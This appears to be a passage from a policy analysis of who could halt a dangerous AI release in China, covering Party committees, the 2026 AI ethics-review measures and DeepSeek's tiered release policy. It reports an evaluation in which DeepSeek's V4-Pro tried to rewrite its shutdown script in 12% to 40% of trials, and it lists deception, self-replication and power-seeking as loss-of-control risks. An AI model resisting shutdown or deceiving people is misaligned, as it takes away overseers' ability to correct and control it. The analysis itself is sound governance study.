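| CVTE, electronics | 6,000 | About 1,700 | Chief strategic resources officer |
| NetEase, internet services | 30,000 | 1,331 | Vice president |
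| Haoyuan Group, tourism | 550 | 66 | Vice president and director of arts and decorations |
| Lion TCR, biotechnology | About 180 | Not reported | Not reported |

The Party was most deeply embedded at CVTE, which had seventeen branches under its main committee. Committee members had Party duties that matched their management jobs, so the member responsible for Party discipline was also the director of risk control. But neither the chief executive nor any board member sat on the committee, and the researchers concluded that Party work was at least formally separate from commercial management.

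NetEase's director of public affairs said its Party organisation had no influence on commercial decisions. At Haoyuan, the founder dominated the board, which made commercial decisions without the Party committee. Lion TCR set up its committee because it was asked to, and its chief executive described the committee's function as mainly symbolic.

Four companies in one relatively liberal province are a narrow basis for conclusions about AI developers. The interviewees also had reasons to understate the Party's role, especially at NetEase, whose shares trade in New York. The findings are still useful because they show how much the committees differ. CVTE's risk director might hear about a dangerous product through their regular work, but Haoyuan's director of arts and decorations probably would not.

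Larger statistical studies have linked Party organisations in private companies to more charitable giving, better social insurance for employees, greener innovation and higher-quality audits. These findings fit the supervisory role in Article 33, but another explanation may be that well-run companies are more willing to host an active committee. The studies provide little evidence about whether a committee would delay a profitable product.

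### Command line or liaison office

Some observers see the committees as part of a system of control. Blanchette (2020), in *From “China Inc.” to “CCP Inc.”*, argues that reforms under Xi Jinping have drastically expanded the state's reach into Chinese firms, partly by integrating Party organisations into them. The Party's own documents offer some support for this. In 2012 its Organisation Department asked private companies to seek guidance from local Party leaders on important management decisions. Outsiders would not know if a company did so by telephone, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that Party committees do not intervene in model releases.

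Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who writes the newsletter ChinAI, objects that people often mention Party committees as if their existence settled whether a Chinese company can resist the government. In ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, he cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and Tencent refused to give data on customers' loans to a national credit-scoring scheme. Companies have also pushed back against draft AI rules. If Party committees passed on binding orders, such refusals should be rare.

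Founders may also want a Party committee. Xu Zewei, a Party member who founded the financial technology company 91finance, told the *Financial Times* that Party-building "has always been very good for corporate development", in an interview quoted by the Lowy Institute. Sixth Tone also says the arrangement often benefits both sides. A committee that gives a founder access to officials acts more as a liaison than as a supervisor.

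The two sides disagree mainly about whether senior officials use the committees to give orders about business. Officials have little need to, because a regulator that wants to stop a launch can call the chief executive directly. This will probably get a faster answer than sending a message through a district Party office to the company's Party secretary. The view of the committees as liaisons therefore seems closer to the truth for ordinary business decisions. Control over content is tighter, particularly at sensitive times such as a Party congress.

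### A Party secretary with a bad test result

If the late test in the cyberattack example had also shown that the model could help an untrained person work with a dangerous pathogen, neither Article 33 nor the Company Law would give the Party secretary a right to see the result. Whether the secretary learned of it would depend on their other job, or on whether a worried engineer told the Party branch. The branch does give Party members a way to raise concerns outside the normal management line.

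The secretary, like a state-appointed director with a background in content, might not understand the result, because it takes a specialist to judge whether a model's laboratory advice would help a beginner. The secretary could ask the company's experts, but they might disagree or work for the manager who wants to launch the model.

Article 17 of the Party constitution also requires a vote on major issues and forbids any member to decide one alone, except in an emergency, when the member must report to the organisation immediately afterwards. A secretary could therefore object first and report afterwards, but this would be a bold step for someone whose Party post depends on approval from above and whose salary depends on the chief executive. Asking the district for instructions would be safer, but the district may have nobody who can assess the test, and a week could easily pass before it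 replied.

Even a Party secretary who objected at once would have no authority to cancel the launch, and would have no access to the servers or the download page unless the secretary's other job provided it. If a senior Party body backed the objection, the company would probably comply, and the halt could last as long as that body wanted. Without such backing, a Party secretary at DeepSeek would have to convince Liang, just as an engineer would.

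## The ethics committee that Chinese law requires

Chinese rules require companies that do sensitive AI research to set up an ethics committee and get its approval before going ahead. Unlike a Party secretary, the committee has explicit legal power to suspend work on a model. But the company funds the committee, and project managers control most of what it learns. There appears to be no public case of an ethics committee stopping a model.

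### The measures of 2023 and 2026

In 2023, the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other Chinese bodies issued general rules on ethics review for all fields of science. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation titled *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). Under the rules, an organisation that works in the life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee if its research touches on ethically sensitive areas.

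The Ethics Measures of 2026 (*人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）*) adapt this system to AI. They took effect on 20 March 2026, although the government announced them only in early April. Ten bodies issued them, as with the 2023 measures, but this time the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) led the group, which included the CAC. The 2023 measures still apply to anything the new ones don't cover. For example, both require five members to attend a meeting, but only the 2023 measures set a minimum committee size, which is seven.

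The committee must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law, and some members must come from outside the organisation. Members serve for up to five years and can be reappointed. A company that has no committee, or whose committee isn't able to do the review adequately, can hire an outside service centre to do it.

### From application to follow-up

The procedure has six steps.

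1. The head of the project applies to the committee. The application describes the algorithms, data, test methods, intended products and expected users. It also includes a risk assessment, an emergency plan and a signed promise to follow the ethics rules.
2. The committee decides whether to accept the application and which procedure to use. If the risks are no greater than those of daily life, two members chosen by the chair can review it.
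3. In other cases at least five members meet, online or in person, and they must include the different kinds of expert. The committee can invite outside advisers, who do not vote.
4. Within 30 calendar days of accepting the application, the committee approves it, asks for changes or refuses. It can extend the deadline in complicated cases.
5. An applicant who objects has three working days to appeal. The appeal goes to the same committee, which has seven working days to decide again if it finds the grounds sufficient.
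6. After approval, the committee reviews the project again, generally at least every 12 months. Under Article 17 it can suspend or terminate the project if necessary.

The full English translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) gives the middle option in step 4 as "approval after modification". But the Chinese text says the committee reviews the project again after the changes, so a company that has to change its model does not yet have approval.

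Under the 2023 measures, a decision needs the support of two thirds of the members present. At a meeting of five that means four votes, so two members can block a new project's approval. They could probably also block a later suspension, although it is not certain that a suspension needs the same majority. A divided committee may therefore be unable to stop a project it has already approved.

### Expert re-examination

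Some projects need a second review by experts whom the authorities choose. The 2023 list of such projects had seven categories, mostly in biology and medicine. The 2026 list consists of the three that concern AI:

- systems that integrate humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion and guide social consciousness;
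- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

The company's own committee reviews the project first. If it approves, the company applies for re-examination, usually to the provincial government, which assembles a panel of at least five experts. Nobody from the company's committee may sit on the panel, and two thirds of all panel members must support the panel's opinion. The panel has 30 days to respond, and the committee then makes the final decision based on that opinion. The two reviews can take 60 days, or longer with an extension. Follow-up reviews are more frequent, generally at least every six months.

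The panel mainly checks whether the committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable. It can ask the committee and the developers to explain themselves, but the 2023 measures don't mention testing the model again. The panel must also consider the needs of technological development and the state of Chinese science, which gives a company some room to argue against a refusal.

### Whether a large language model would escape re-examination

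Article 26 of the Ethics Measures of 2026 exempts some activities from expert re-examination, and the exemption could cover many of the best-known models. To qualify, an activity must already be subject to registration, filing, licensing or similar regulation, in areas such as synthetic media, recommendation algorithms or generative AI services. That regulation must also make compliance with ethics requirements a condition of approval or a subject of supervision.

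The 2023 measures had a similar exemption, but the only kind of regulation it named was administrative approval. The new version adds registration and filing, which extends the exemption to lighter forms of control. MIIT's Science and Technology Department (2026) explains in *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* that the exemption reduces companies' compliance burden.

A new chatbot for the Chinese public needs re-examination only if it is on the list, and the category for systems that can mobilise public opinion seems to fit best. The filing duty for generative AI services uses a similar phrase. It covers services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", as the lawyers 解 and 赵 (2023) explain in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*. The ethics list is worded more narrowly, since a system must be able both to mobilise opinion and to guide social consciousness. A chatbot with millions of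 users could plausibly do both, but a model that only writes code probably could not.

If the chatbot is on the list, it should meet the first condition of the exemption, because it has to complete a filing before launch. It is less certain to meet the second. Geopolitechs writes that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, which would help satisfy the second condition. But none of the 37 articles of the Ethics Measures of 2026 requires this, so the requirement would have to come from the filing rules or from practice. Given MIIT's stated aim, officials will probably read the condition generously and let the chatbot skip re-examination.

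It would be harder to exempt a model that the company uses only internally or publishes only as weights. *平衡与发展* (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023) points out that the filing rules don't cover research and internal use. If such a model has no filing, it doesn't meet the first condition and would need re-examination if it is on the list. Oddly, a model could then get a stricter ethics review because it has no public service.

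The code-writing model in the cyberattack example might avoid re-examination without an exemption, because the ability to write attack code does not put a model on the list. The model would qualify for the list more easily if the company were developing it as an autonomous agent to run, say, a power station.

The exemption covers only the second review. An exempt model still needs approval from the company's own committee. It also remains on the list, so the six-month limit between follow-up reviews still seems to apply.

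### How quickly a committee could suspend a model

Suppose the committee approved the code-writing model months ago. The bad test result arrives on a Monday, and the company plans to publish the weights the following Monday.

The head of the project has to report a change in risk "promptly", but no rule sets a deadline in days. If the report reaches the committee on Tuesday, the chair could call an online meeting for Wednesday, because the measures set no minimum notice. If five members attend and four vote for suspension, the order is ready on Wednesday evening, five days before the launch.

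The project head could appeal until the following Monday. If the committee found the grounds sufficient, it would have until the Wednesday two weeks after the original order to decide again. The measures do not make clear whether the order stays in force during the appeal. If it lapsed, the company could publish the weights on schedule.

The committee could also act much more slowly. Under the 2023 measures, after a report of changed risk, the committee weighs the risks and benefits, suggests whether to continue or suspend the work, and carries out a new review if necessary. A new review can take 30 days, and neither set of measures automatically freezes an approved project in the meantime. If the committee opened a review on Tuesday without ordering a suspension, the weights could be online more than three weeks before the review was due.

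| Step | Ordinary procedure | Emergency procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Project head reports the new risk | Promptly, with no fixed limit | Promptly, with no fixed limit |
| Committee suspends the work | No fixed limit; possible within a day or two | No separate rule |
| Committee completes a new review | 30 days | 72 hours, or 36 if re-examination follows |
| Experts re-examine a listed project | Another 30 days | About 36 hours |
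| Project head appeals | 3 working days | No separate rule |

The last 36 hours in the emergency column are an inference. The 2023 measures set a 72-hour limit that includes expert re-examination, and the Ethics Measures of 2026 give the committee 36 of those hours, which would leave 36 for the re-examination.

The emergency procedure is for public emergencies and similar situations. It seems meant mainly for approving urgent research quickly, for example during an epidemic, so a bad test result inside one company might not qualify. The committee doesn't need the emergency procedure to suspend a project, because it can do that in an ordinary follow-up review without waiting 30 days.

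The longest delay is therefore likely to come before the committee hears of the problem. A project head could spend ten days repeating the test and still claim to have reported promptly. If no one reports the problem, the next scheduled review might be almost a year away.

### What the committee can find out

The project head writes the risk assessment, proposes the test methods and reports any changes. The committee can ask for documents during a follow-up review and call in the applicant to answer questions. Neither set of measures gives the committee a right to run its own tests or to receive every safety evaluation automatically.

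Falsifying documents is a violation, but an application can mislead without containing anything false. The project head could test the model only with the company's guardrails on and truthfully report that it refused to write attack code. The committee would not learn how dangerous the weights are without those guardrails unless a member asked.

A company might also describe a new version of a model as a minor change to an approved project. If the change does not worsen the balance of risk and benefit, two committee members can review it under the simplified procedure. The case goes to a full meeting if either reviewer has doubts or the two disagree, but the chair chooses both reviewers, and they depend on the project head's account of what has changed.

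The 2023 measures allow anyone, including an engineer who knows about the test, to report an ethics violation to the company or the authorities. The Ethics Measures of 2026 require both to keep channels open for such reports. An engineer at DeepSeek could use these channels if Liang disagreed, although the measures offer no specific protection against losing a job. A dangerous test result is not a violation in itself, so the complaint would be stronger if the project head had hidden the result from the committee.

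### Whether the committee can refuse

The company must provide its committee with staff, an office and money, and take effective measures to let it work independently. Members must give their opinions independently and withdraw from cases where they have a conflict of interest. Obstructing a review is a violation.

A member who opposes a launch can cite these duties, but the measures do little to protect that member's job. They give nobody outside the company the power to appoint or keep members. The committee must include outsiders, but they need not form a majority, and the rest can be company employees. Liang could probably influence who sits on DeepSeek's committee.

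The company must register the committee's members and charter on a national platform, update the entry when either changes, and submit a report on the committee's work by 31 March each year. If a company replaced three members the day after they opposed a launch, officials could notice if they were looking, but the measures do not require them to approve the change.

Geopolitechs compares the system of continuing reviews to the regulation of medicines. The comparison fits the follow-up reviews, but an AI company, unlike a pharmaceutical company, sets up the body that approves its own work.

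An order to suspend could still be fairly hard to undo. If lifting it counts as a review decision, two thirds of the committee members present would have to agree, while a founder who has stopped a release can reverse that decision alone. A chief executive could tell staff to ignore the order, but the company would be taking a legal risk.

### Criteria without a danger threshold

Article 15 requires the committee to consider human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, traceability and privacy. The article does not set a level of capability at which a model becomes too dangerous to develop or release.

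The controllability criterion covers whether a system stays reliable in unusual conditions and whether users can direct it and intervene. Although it sounds like the criterion closest to a safety test, a model that writes attack code for a criminal could pass, because its user is fully in control. The well-being criterion would give the committee a better basis for refusal, because it includes whether a project's risks are reasonable in relation to its benefits.

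A broad criterion lets the committee refuse a model because of a danger that nobody foresaw when the rules were written, and a company cannot defend a model by showing that it falls just below a limit. But the project head can argue just as easily that the benefits to programmers outweigh the risk. Without a threshold, the outcome depends heavily on who attends and how well they understand the test.

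Public descriptions of the rules suggest that officials had other risks in mind too. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) names algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence. CSET's translation of the earlier draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, summarises the purpose of review as confirming that AI does not endanger human lives or undermine the Party-led social order. A model that helps a beginner work with a dangerous pathogen clearly raises the concern about human lives, but a committee still has to decide how much help is acceptable.

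Chinese authorities have written more detailed criteria for medical imaging. In August 2026, a national ethics subcommittee issued guidelines calling for algorithms to reach suitable levels of sensitivity (how well they detect disease) and specificity (how well they avoid false alarms). The guidelines also say developers should check that results hold across different devices, hospitals and groups of patients, according to 科技日报's *从原则倡导到精细指导* (2026). Similar guidance for large language models could specify which cyberattack tests to run and require testers to remove the guardrails first.

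Committees would also need people who can apply it. Liu Junrong, an ethicist at Guangzhou Medical University, says in 中国科学报's *AI与伦理* (2026) that review committees vary widely in ability and that some need outside advisers. Liu was talking about medicine, where ethics committees are well established, so newer committees at AI companies may well have the same problem. Liu also thinks ethics should be a "navigator" for technology rather than a "brake". A committee with this attitude might improve a model during development but hesitate to stop it a week before launch.

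### Whether publishing weights is a covered activity

The Ethics Measures of 2026 apply to "scientific research, technology development and other activities" in China that may pose ethical risks. They do not mention the publication of model weights. A company could argue that development ends when training and testing are complete, and that publishing the weights is a business decision outside the committee's authority. On this reading, the committee could suspend further work on the code-writing model but could not stop the company from publishing the finished version.

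There are good arguments against this. The phrase "other activities" is open-ended, and companies must apply ethical requirements throughout the process. The application must describe the intended products and users and, under the 2023 measures, the form in which the results will be announced. A committee that approves a project therefore approves, at least in outline, a plan for releasing the model. Going beyond the approved scope is a violation.

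A committee could use the last point to protect its power by approving a model only as a hosted service and requiring a new application before anyone publishes the weights. A company that published them without applying would then exceed its approval, however the rules define a covered activity. It would have a much better defence if the original approval covered "release" without saying how.

### Penalties

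The Ethics Measures of 2026 have no penalty scheme of their own, as SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese technical standards and regulation, notes in *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026). Article 32 refers violations to other legislation, including the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress.

The 2023 measures list working without approval among the main violations. They do not specifically mention ignoring a suspension order, but this would probably count as working without approval or fall under the catch-all for other violations. The authorities would still need a law that provides for a fine to impose one. A company could publish a dangerous model without leaking personal data or breaching a network, so the laws on those subjects might not apply. The law on scientific progress seems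 the most likely basis for a fine.

Companies are also the first to investigate their own ethics violations. If the company or its leaders are under suspicion, a higher authority investigates instead. If there is no higher authority, the provincial science department does. Committee members can be penalised for abuse of power, favouritism or neglect of duty. A member who ignores a bad test result and approves a model therefore takes some personal risk, which may strengthen the position of anyone who wants to refuse approval.

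### The pilot and enforcement so far

On 9 May 2026, MIIT announced an AI ethics review pilot, to run from 1 June to 30 November in provinces that host national AI pilot zones. Companies and research institutions there were to carry out ethics reviews across key industries, according to MLex's *China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026). Each province was to nominate one or two cities, help organisations set up ethics committees, and open review centres for those without a committee. SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026) adds that the pilot was meant to produce more than five standards and a database of risk cases.

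The plan called for provincial authorities to conduct at least three expert re-examinations during the pilot. That is a small number compared with the number of new products. In January and February 2026 alone, 48 new generative AI services completed their filings nationwide, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). The low target suggests that officials wanted to test the procedure or expected the exemption to remove most cases.

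MIIT monitored progress monthly and promised recognition, policy support and funding to regions that did well. A city can show that it has opened a review centre or drafted a standard more easily than it can show that a committee prevented a disaster, so these rewards may do more to get committees set up than to make them strict.

On 26 August, MIIT said that several cities were carrying out reviews under the pilot (新京报, *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查*, 2026), but it announced no results. The pilot ended on 30 November, but the cities still have to submit reports for evaluation. There appear to be no public figures yet on how many projects their committees refused or suspended.

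No penalty under the 2026 Ethics Measures appears to have been made public. The CAC ran the summer's large enforcement campaign and had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products by the end of the campaign's first phase, according to the July digest from the law firm 植德律师事务所, *人工智能月刊* (2026).

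## DeepSeek's release policy and other company rules

DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 requires an internal ethics committee to approve publishing the weights of the company's most capable models. If the committee can't agree, the weights stay private. But the tiers that determine which models need approval loosen whenever a rival releases something stronger, and DeepSeek has not said whether Liang can overrule the committee. Other Chinese developers appear to have published much less about how they make release decisions.

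### A document that stayed online for about a day

DeepSeek published its 12-page *AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary* in the Transparency Center on its website on the evening of 3 December. The document was gone the next day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report with screenshots of the page from both days. Users had already saved copies, and journalists had described the contents in detail.

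DeepSeek appears to have given no public reason for removing the document. It may have found a mistake, published too early or heard from a regulator. The rules may still be in force, because the document summarises an internal framework that DeepSeek can go on using. But outsiders no longer have an official text to hold the company to, and would struggle to notice if the rules changed.

### The four risk areas

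The policy deals with dangers that could cause harm on a large scale, which DeepSeek sorts into four areas:

- *Cyberattacks*: the model could help someone carry out large-scale attacks.
- *Chemical and biological risks*: the model could make it easier to design, obtain, release or spread a weapon.
- *Harmful manipulation*: the model could persuade or deceive large numbers of people, or sway people who make important decisions.
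- *Loss of control*: people could no longer reliably steer, change or shut down the model. This area includes deception, self-replication, seeking power and resisting changes to the model's goals, according to 新京报's *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026).

Before a release, testers have to determine what the model can do in each area, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in the planned release channel can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. As 刘 points out, DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive but shows no tendency to do so from one that does deceive. That distinction is more useful for a hosted service than for open weights, because retraining can change a downloaded model's tendencies.

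DeepSeek also plans to test models during training and at major updates. If safety scores fall or fluctuate unexpectedly, staff are to look for the cause and adjust the training data, the training method or the systems that detect misuse. Staff could therefore find a dangerous ability months before launch, when a delay would be less disruptive than in the final week.

According to 智东西's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), the assessors then record how severe the harm from each danger would be, how likely it is and how uncertain they are. They also record the model's marginal contribution, meaning how much it adds to the existing danger, and its cumulative contribution, which presumably means how much it adds together with other releases.

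### Separate approvals for the app and the weights

DeepSeek requires one approval to offer a model in its app and another to release it for download, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). For the download approval, testers switch off the guardrails and repeat the tests in all four areas.

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess its V4-Pro model, and Concordia published the results on 25 November. In one test, according to ChinaTechNews, the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 12% of the time with guardrails and 40% of the time without them. Someone who tested only the hosted version would have seen less than a third as many attempts.

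Tests with the guardrails switched off measure how the weights behave as DeepSeek publishes them, but not how they behave after a malicious user has spent a few days training them to stop refusing. The policy partly addresses this, because DeepSeek is to prefer safeguards that still work after release for more capable models. Removing dangerous material from the training data is probably the best such safeguard, since teaching a model something it never learned is harder than training it to stop refusing.

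DeepSeek also counts its licence and terms of use among the safeguards for open weights, but these seem weak. The company mostly uses the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that allows any use. Any ban on weapons work would have to be in a separate document, which people planning a cyberattack would ignore anyway.

### How the tiers work

DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the leading closed models, which people can use only through a service the developer controls. It then uses the comparison to place the model in one of three tiers in each risk area.

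| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Requirements for a hosted service | Requirements for open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment | Ordinary assessment, including tests without guardrails |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis and strict safeguards; possibly committee approval | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without guardrails and committee approval; DeepSeek must also consider a phased release |
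| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, but no special bar | Committee approval, plus a red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin |

A red-line analysis compares the risk that remains after safeguards with the red line for that danger. The gap between the two is the safety margin. DeepSeek must find a safety margin for an L3 model and record it internally before it can publish the model's weights.

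Overall benchmark rankings don't affect the tier. A model that trails its rivals on average could still be the best in the world at finding software flaws, and one L3 result is enough to trigger the strictest conditions for the weights.

Press accounts differ on whether the committee must approve an L2 model for release in the app, as it must for open weights. 智东西 lists the committee's explicit approval as a general condition for L2, while 刘 and 新京报 mention it only for open weights. If the rule covers only open weights, DeepSeek could offer its most dangerous models to millions of app users without the committee's approval.

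In every tier, DeepSeek's policy is not to release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It is not clear who makes that judgement for an L1 model, which needs no committee approval.

### The committee that approves open weights

The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, they come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts when necessary.

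It considers major changes to the policy and receives risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. It is therefore more likely to see a bad test result than it would be under the 2026 Ethics Measures alone, which leave much of the reporting to the head of the project. ChinaTechNews reports that the policy also keeps the teams that test models organisationally separate from the teams that release them, but both still work for the same chief executive.

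DeepSeek's policy requires explicit approval to release the weights of an L2 or L3 model, so a divided vote keeps them private. By contrast, if an ethics committee is divided over whether to use its legal power to suspend a project, the work probably continues.

#### Whether it is the committee the law requires

DeepSeek's AI science and technology ethics committee (人工智能科技伦理委员会) is probably the committee described in the Ethics Measures. Its name matches the language of the Ethics Measures, and its minimum size is the same as in the 2023 measures. A company would have little reason to set up a second body under that name.

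However, the membership of DeepSeek's committee doesn't quite match what the law requires, which is a committee that includes people from outside the organisation and an expert in ethics. All seven teams on DeepSeek's list are internal, none is an ethics team, and outside experts attend by invitation. DeepSeek may have outside members who aren't mentioned in the summary. If not, its committee either doesn't meet the legal requirements or is separate from the one the law requires. Companies must make an entry on the national ethics platform, and DeepSeek's entry would show which explanation is correct.

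#### Who appoints the members and how they vote

DeepSeek has not publicly explained either. If this is the legally required committee, the two-thirds rule in the 2023 measures should apply to its ethics reviews. Otherwise, DeepSeek can choose its own voting rule.

The choice between a simple majority and a two-thirds rule could decide a close case. Suppose the committee has seven members, one from each team. The members from management, the model team, product and operations want to publish the weights of a model that is very good at cyberattacks, and those from security, legal and policy object. A simple majority would approve publication by four votes to three, but a two-thirds rule would require five votes, so the three opponents could block it.

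The policy seems to allow more members, because seven is only a minimum. If someone added two from the product team, the vote would become six to three, exactly two thirds, and the release would go ahead. The power to appoint members, which Liang probably has, may therefore matter more than the voting rule.

#### Whether the founder can overrule it

The published descriptions of the policy do not cover whether Liang can overrule the committee. He could also sit on the committee as a member of management.

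If the committee is the ethics committee that the measures require, publishing weights it has refused could count as working without ethics approval, although a company might argue that the measures don't cover publication. If it is only an internal body, Liang would be breaking a company policy, which the company can change. The committee considers major amendments, but it might only give an opinion on them. Liang also controls almost all the votes in the company, so the committee would have nowhere to appeal if it refused to give way.

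An open override would still be risky, because the staff on the committee would know about it and some of them might resign or tell a regulator. A quiet conversation with the chair before the vote would be easier and would probably leave no record.

### A model that is dangerous only at cyberattacks

The table shows how a hypothetical model would move through the process. The model is L1 in chemical and biological risks, manipulation and loss of control, but L3 in cyberattacks, and DeepSeek wants to put it in the app and publish the weights. The order of the steps is partly an inference, as are most of the entries in the last column.

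| Step | What happens to this model | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Testing | Testers find that it matches the leading closed models at cyberattacks | The testers can raise the alarm, but have no known power to block a release |
| 2. Tiering | The L3 result in one area outweighs the three L1 results | Whoever assigns the tier can send the model to a stricter review |
| 3. App launch | Staff check whether guardrails control the risk | The managers who approve the launch, and perhaps the committee |
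| 4. Tests without guardrails | Testers measure what a person with the weights could do | The testers, in practice, if they have not finished |
| 5. Red-line analysis | Analysts look for a safety margin | The analysts, if they find no margin |
| 6. Committee approval | Members vote on the weights | The committee, by refusing or failing to agree |
| 7. Upload | Staff publish the weights and a description of the model | Liang, a senior manager or, briefly, the staff with the passwords |

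DeepSeek would most likely release the model in the app and keep the weights private. It could also try to remove the dangerous skill and test the model again. If the new version scored below the strongest open-weight model on cyberattack tests, it would be L1 in every area and would no longer need the committee's approval.

Tiering therefore deserves the closest scrutiny. A tester who underestimates a model, perhaps by giving it too little time or poor tools, can place it in L1 when it belongs in L3, and steps 5 and 6 are then skipped. As far as is publicly known, nobody on the committee has to approve the tier first. To protect its power, the committee could ask to see the cyberattack results for every model, including those in L1.

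Members would also hear arguments for publication. According to the policy, open weights can help defenders, who can run the model on their own machines and build security tools with it. A hospital that can't send its data to DeepSeek's servers might benefit greatly. But this argument better supports a phased release that reaches defenders first, because the hospital needs time to find and fix its weak points and an attacker needs only one of them.

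The bad result might also arrive after the committee has approved the weights but before the upload. DeepSeek could still pause, since it promises not to proceed when the risk is unacceptable. It is less clear whether the committee can withdraw its approval on its own. If it is the committee the law requires, it might be able to use its legal power to suspend the project instead.

### Tiers that move when rivals release models

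The boundaries between the tiers depend on other companies. Call the new model's score in a risk area *m*, the score of the strongest open-weight model *o*, and the score of the leading closed model *c*. When *c* is higher than *o*, the tiers are:

- L1 if *m* < *o*
- L2 if *o* ≤ *m* < *c*
- L3 if *m* ≥ *c*

As an invented example, suppose the scores are the percentage of tasks a model completes in a cyberattack test, and DeepSeek's new model scores 84%.

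| Situation | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | DeepSeek's model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 50% | 80% | 84% | L3 |
| A rival launches a stronger closed model | 50% | 90% | 84% | L2 |
| Another rival publishes stronger weights | 86% | 90% | 84% | L1 |

DeepSeek's model is equally good at cyberattacks in the first and last rows, but the requirements for publishing its weights drop from a documented safety margin and the committee's approval to just the ordinary assessment. A manager who expected a difficult L3 review could therefore avoid it by waiting for a competitor to release first.

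A reasonable argument for this design is that if criminals can already download a model that scores 86%, one that scores 84% gives them little new, and withholding it mainly hurts honest users. The rule also lets the committee spend its time on models that could add to the existing danger.

The case is weaker than it looks. The weaker model might be much cheaper to run, so more people could use it. The rival might also have published its weights by mistake or without testing them, in which case DeepSeek would be relying on the rival's judgement. And if several companies use the same rule, each small step can justify the next, because once one company publishes a model slightly above the old limit after a full review, the others may publish anything below the new limit with less scrutiny.

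DeepSeek's assessors could catch this drift when they record a model's cumulative contribution to the danger. A fixed red line would protect better, but the policy requires a red-line analysis only at L2 and above. If the strongest open-weight model had already crossed a red line, DeepSeek could publish a slightly weaker model without comparing it with that line. The general promise not to release a model with unacceptable risk would still apply, but no committee would have to check compliance.

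Closed models usually sit behind their developers' guardrails, so they may refuse tasks they could do, and DeepSeek may underestimate them. This error is on the safe side because it makes DeepSeek's own model look closer to the frontier and pushes it towards L3. The definitions also conflict if an open-weight model overtakes the leading closed ones. A new model that scored between them would be L1 because it is below the strongest open model, but also L3 because it is above the leading closed model. Treating it as L3 would be the cautious choice.

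### The red lines DeepSeek borrows

For its red lines, DeepSeek refers to version 2.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory. DeepSeek's analysis covers five types of red line across the four risk areas, according to 观察者网, and it defines the risk by three factors:

- the deployment environment, meaning where the model runs and what it can reach;
- the threat source, meaning who or what would cause the harm;
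- the enabling capability, meaning what the model contributes.

A company that hosts its model has some influence over what the model can do, who uses it and the environment it runs in. It could limit a model that writes attack code to security teams whose identity it has checked, and stop the model from connecting to outside networks. Once the weights are public, the company can't choose the users or the environment. A red-line analysis of open weights should therefore assume a capable and hostile user, and its result depends almost entirely on what the model can do.

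The framework's first version also had "yellow lines" as early warnings. A model below the yellow line could be deployed routinely, and one between the yellow and red lines needed stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. These limits don't loosen when a rival releases a stronger model. DeepSeek's policy combines the two approaches. It sets the level of scrutiny for a release based on rivals' models and uses red lines to determine whether the riskiest weights can be released.

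Neither of the framework's publishers can stop a DeepSeek release. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no fixed numerical limits, according to ChinaTechNews. Its experts therefore have to decide how close to a red line is too close, and even careful experts could disagree about the same test. Concordia, an outside organization, evaluated V4-Pro, but DeepSeek commissioned the evaluation and Concordia helped write the red lines. An evaluator that was not commissioned by DeepSeek and did not help write the red lines would be a stronger check.

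### What DeepSeek has not promised

DeepSeek is to publish a model card, a public description of the model, with every release. The card will state that DeepSeek carried out the assessment, name the risk areas, summarise the test results (including external ones) and give the reasons for the release. These disclosures are useful, and a card that left out cyberattacks would be a warning sign.

DeepSeek does not commit to publishing the full safety-margin analysis for an L3 model, so outsiders would see the conclusion but could not check the reasoning behind it. It also does not appear to promise to announce a refusal. Because a model card is published only when a model is released, outsiders could not tell whether the committee had blocked dangerous releases or had never met.

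The approval rules cover open weights and the services DeepSeek offers through its website and API. They do not clearly cover a model that only DeepSeek's own staff use, so the committee may have no formal vote on internal use. The company promises to protect its systems against weight theft and unauthorised access.

DeepSeek can also rewrite the policy. It describes the policy as an internal framework that can evolve, according to 每经网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). Some flexibility is sensible when models change every few months, but a company under commercial pressure could also use it to move a model from L3 to L2 without needing any outside body's agreement.

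### Other companies' rules

DeepSeek's policy is reportedly the first in China to deal specifically with the risks of publishing the weights of frontier models. Its competitors have made safety promises, but these mostly leave open who decides whether to halt a deployment.

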